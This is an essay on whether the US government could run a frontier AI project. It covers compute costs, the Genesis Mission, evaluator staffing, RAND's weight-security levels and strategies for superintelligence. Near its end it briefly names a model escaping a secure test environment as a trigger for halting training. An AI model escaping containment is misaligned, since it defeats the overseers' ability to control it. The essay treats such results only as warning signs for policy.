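Berg and Ho suppose that a project spends $244 billion a year for three years and then uses all its chips to train one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Hardware takes 80 per cent of the money. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at first, and 30 per cent more each year. The chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations:

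0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

With $122 billion a year, the estimate would be half as large. A second method, which assumes that the government pools most of the Nvidia chips in the United States (the equivalent of 27 million H100s), gives about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results and is about 500 times the largest training run they knew of in mid-2025.

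The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this from gas plants already planned for 2027, using the Defense Production Act to get equipment faster. They are less sure about the chips, since a war over Taiwan could cut off supply and such a large buyer would push up prices. The project would also have to do smaller trial runs first, and extra money can't shorten those much.

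Private spending has since passed both of Berg and Ho's budgets. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest about three times the larger budget in 2026, or six times the smaller one. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so no company is putting anything like $244 billion into one training run. But a government with that budget would be one large buyer among several, and it might have to wait for deliveries. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with new capacity.

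### Algorithms have mattered more

A project that copied Berg and Ho's plan might also be wrong to spend so heavily on compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) finds that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the training run in the formula would be more than 1,000 times as large as theirs.

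IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Most of these gains must have come from later training, mainly reinforcement learning.

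Compute still matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning uses it too, researchers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The pattern may be changing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's first-stage training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved greatly since.

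A government can buy chips, but the best methods for developing AI are not for sale. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, the rate underlying the MIRI draft treaty. A project using methods two years out of date would need nine times as much compute as the leaders to match them. It could avoid this only by hiring people who know the methods or getting the companies to share them.

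### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and officials compare it to the Manhattan Project. Power Magazine's *DOE’s ‘Genesis Mission’ Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* describes its main infrastructure, a platform that will connect the supercomputers, data and scientific instruments of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. About 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff will contribute.

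In July 2026 the department chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, with $293 million to fund them. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4 (MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*). The largest project will spend $60 million over three years using AI to build and run nuclear plants. Nearly all the rest are small teams, which were due to get $500,000 to $750,000 each for nine months (FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*). In October the department gave 12 more projects a total of $159 million for longer work (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026). The first-year total is 297 projects (The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*, 2026).

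More than 15 agencies contribute to the Genesis Mission's wider budget of more than $5 billion (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). This budget is about 0.7 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest this year.

The programme differs from a frontier project even more in purpose than in budget. None of its projects aims to build the most capable general-purpose model. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, told FedScoop that it is "AI for something — for science, for engineering". Its teams get advanced AI models from industry partners, according to Mint's *US Dept of Energy announces first projects under Genesis Mission RFA*. The laboratories are also preparing decades of their research data to train new models for science, some of which will be classified.

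The laboratories could still help a national project, since they have guarded sites, cleared staff and experience running very large computers. They also have some central direction. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reports that Gil meets the 17 directors every week.

Two features of the programme would be weaknesses in a frontier project. The director of Oak Ridge expects only about a tenth of the projects to reach the second phase, and Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that some scientists think nine months is too short a trial for basic research. The programme also depends on companies that may quarrel with the government. Anthropic was among the first partners, but a few weeks after its dispute with the Pentagon began, it was no longer listed on the programme's website.

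### Hiring people who can judge a model

Ord divides the work of the Manhattan Project into "grind", which a government can speed up with money and labour, and "insight", which depends on a few very able people. The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Bad conditions led to high turnover, so about half a million people worked on it at some point. By one estimate, 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists. The scientific work accounted for only 8 per cent of the total cost, but no country could have found many more top physicists during the war, however much it spent.

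People with rare AI skills already have employers. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models, and knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, are found mainly in the frontier companies. Governments can't easily outbid these companies for staff. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million.

Governments have nevertheless built some expertise. The sizes in the table are from 2024 and 2025.

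| Body | Size | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its forerunner (2024) | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff (2025) | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff, not all of them technical (2025) | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models, with fines of up to 3% of world turnover |
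| Cyberspace Administration of China | Not published | Companies must pass an assessment before offering many public chatbots |

The British institute's yearly budget would have covered less than two days of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. It can still test models well because testing a model is much cheaper than training one, but it depends on developers' goodwill. The EU has strong powers, but its office is small and must also carry out its other duties under the AI Act. A government would need both strong legal powers and skilled evaluators. The evaluators are probably harder to get, since training a hundred good ones takes longer than passing a law.

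Skilled evaluators would also need to know which results should worry them. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models tell the government about their safety tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it did not require any particular test. Of the companies' own frameworks she reviewed in 2025, only xAI's named the benchmarks it would use, and even xAI had not decided which scores would make it act.

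### Five levels of security

In 2024, RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo set out five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
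| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To reach SL5, a developer would have to train and study its models on networks with no outside connection. Special hardware would let people use a model without being able to read its weights. The developer would also have to check its suppliers, guard its buildings and watch its staff, since an attacker might bribe or threaten an employee. RAND thought reaching SL5 would take at least five years and the help of national security agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this work as a reason companies may be unable to protect powerful models alone.

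A government could also limit how much data can leave the site. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the site can send out one gigabyte a day. A thief who controlled the whole connection would need 1,000 days to copy the model, by which time it would be obsolete. One gigabyte is about 170 million words, which is plenty for a research team. The same limit would be far too low for a company with 500 million users, because it allows less than one word per user each day.

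A secret national project could therefore accept SL5 more easily than a company that sells its best model to the public. A company could get part of the benefit by keeping its newest models on an isolated site and selling older ones from ordinary data centres. It would then earn less from each new model, so it would probably do this only if the law required it or a subsidy supported it.

### Decisions every few months

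Hastings-Woodhouse compares how much a model's effective compute can grow before its developer must test it again. Effective compute counts improvements in methods as well as extra chips. Under the frameworks she examined, OpenAI had to test again whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic when it quadrupled and Google DeepMind when it grew sixfold.

If each year compute grows fourfold (the trend Berg and Ho started from) and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. OpenAI's rule would then require new tests about every three months, Anthropic's every seven and Google DeepMind's every nine. In the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start, effective compute would grow about fortyfold. Officials who wanted to review each step would need standing authority, because they couldn't ask for a new law every time.

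They would have even less time in an emergency. CRITIC, the system for urgent intelligence, cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. A fast message helps only if its recipients know what to do. In exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players acting as American officials faced a Chinese campaign that exploited anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. They struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, and found that state and local officials might have to react first, without clear contact with federal agencies. Seven two-hour games can't show how a real government would perform, but they suggest which arrangements it should settle beforehand.

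### Programmes that outlast a president

Apollo's spending peaked three years before the landing, and the programme survived Kennedy's death and a change of party in the White House. Political support for American energy research was less durable. In 1977 President Carter called the effort to address the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support plants that industry thought too risky. The corporation closed in 1986, after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration gave it little support.

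Stine explains the difference partly by goals and customers. The bomb and the Moon landing each had a single goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had to make fuel cheaper, cleaner and more secure, aims that sometimes conflicted, and private buyers decided whether a technology succeeded. AI is closer to energy in both respects. A future president might reasonably ask why the government should pay for models that companies already sell, or might care more about jobs than about China.

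Governments have a poor record so far of keeping AI oversight in place. Biden's order was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, and it lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. The British institute survived a change of government in 2024, though ministers later renamed it and narrowed its focus to security. The EU's powers are in a statute, so one new leader can't remove them. But a statute can go out of date, so it should let an expert agency change thresholds without letting a president abolish the agency.

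### What every position needs

Technical staff, the ability to evaluate models and an emergency plan would be useful no matter who builds the models. Even a government that favours free competition needs to know whether a new model can attack the power grid. It also has reason to protect model weights, because stolen weights help criminals and rivals under any arrangement. Common limits or a joint project would require further capabilities, such as inspectors and ways to verify what other countries are doing.

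Running frontier development as a single project is the only option that would require the government to take charge of most frontier compute, bring the companies' researchers together and choose which methods to pursue. The government would also have to replace the investment and customer feedback that companies now get from the market. Those tasks account for most of the cost and nearly all of the legal difficulty.

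Governments also need to use the advances that companies and universities produce. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that such advances will soon spread to America's rivals, so Washington needs a "conversion machine" to turn them into security capabilities first. A country that built the best model but handed it to unprepared agencies might gain less than one that quickly adopted a slightly weaker model.

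### Prepare first, choose later?

RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) recommends building capacity before settling on a strategy for superintelligence, because committing too early or too late would close off options. The proposal has four parts, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (*Import AI 473*, 2026): researching safety and preparing for social disruption, developing tools to monitor AI and verify agreements, reforming the security agencies, and helping citizens, companies and officials respond.

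RAND considers seven strategies, several of which resemble positions in the debate over central planning. In "Dominance", the United States leads and suppresses its rivals. In "Co-Development", it builds safe superintelligence with a group that includes China. In "Deterrence", it stops its own frontier work and prevents anyone else's, by force if necessary. "Preparedness" relies on voluntary commitments and outside testing, "Moratorium" on a verified worldwide halt, and "Acceleration" on markets. "Continuity of Society" would build protected settlements in case everything else fails.

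The best choice depends on five uncertainties. The last column adds the capacity that would probably help most with each one.

| Uncertainty | If the answer is yes | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | Model evaluation |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building and using it becomes more attractive | Alignment research |
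| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperative limits become possible | Verification |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | A national strategy may make sense | Intelligence on rivals |
| Can a government suppress AI programmes by controlling technology? | Deterrence becomes possible | Tracking of chips |

A simple calculation shows when it is better to prepare before making a decision. Suppose a government has two options and an even chance of choosing the wrong one, which would cause a loss of 100 units. If it chooses now, its expected loss is 50 units. If it spends a year and 5 units preparing, the chance of a mistake falls to 20 per cent and the total expected loss falls to 25 units, plus any harm from the delay. Preparing is better if the delay causes less than 25 units of harm. It could easily cause more if dangerous models might arrive within that year.

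These numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who agree about the uncertainties could still disagree about RAND's advice. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 should probably prepare first, but someone who shares the fear Amodei expressed in September, of a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, should want some limits now, even badly designed ones.

Waiting is also less neutral than RAND's approach implies. Clark thinks American policy is already mostly "Acceleration", which he compares to improving a car's engine without adding brakes or seat belts. While officials prepare, companies keep training models, and some options get harder. For example, unrecorded chips accumulate, which makes a later halt harder to verify. Some preparations also favour one outcome. A huge government data centre at a secret site would make a national project easier, and China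 might take it as a sign that the project had begun.

This is a reason to be selective about what to build first. Evaluators, chip records and crisis plans are cheap, and a government could use them under almost any strategy. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) had already recommended "no-regret steps" of this kind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the United States has less reason to join an all-out race. A trillion-dollar cluster is a much bigger commitment and should wait until officials have better answers to the five questions.

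Preparation also needs a deadline, or a government could use it to avoid an unpopular choice. Congress could fund the evaluators now and specify which test results would force a decision, such as a model escaping a secure test environment or doing most of the work of building its successor. It could also give regulators a temporary power to halt training if one of those results occurs, so that the government has more than a few days to choose between common limits and a single project.
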